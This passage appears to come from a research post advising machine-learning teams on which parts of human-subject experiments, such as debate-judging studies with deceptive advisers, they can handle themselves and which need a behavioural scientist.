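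Machine-learning researchers can quickly learn the parts of human experiments that have a standard procedure. These include recruiting through Prolific, assigning people at random, writing comprehension questions, running a pilot, calculating a sample size, and publishing predictions and exclusion rules in advance. They may already be better than most psychologists at building the website where participants read debates and vote. The behavioural scientist in the earlier AISI post would guide the colleagues who built this website.

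Teams should leave to a specialist the decisions that look simple but determine what the study can show, such as what to compare a method with, what participants will infer from the instructions, and whether a rating measures what it is supposed to measure. A specialist should also handle statistical models that include both judges and questions, especially when each person answers only a few questions. The same applies to studies in which an adviser lies about something that affects people's health. A machine-learning researcher can read about debriefing in an hour, but someone who has run such studies is more likely to notice which participants will need it.
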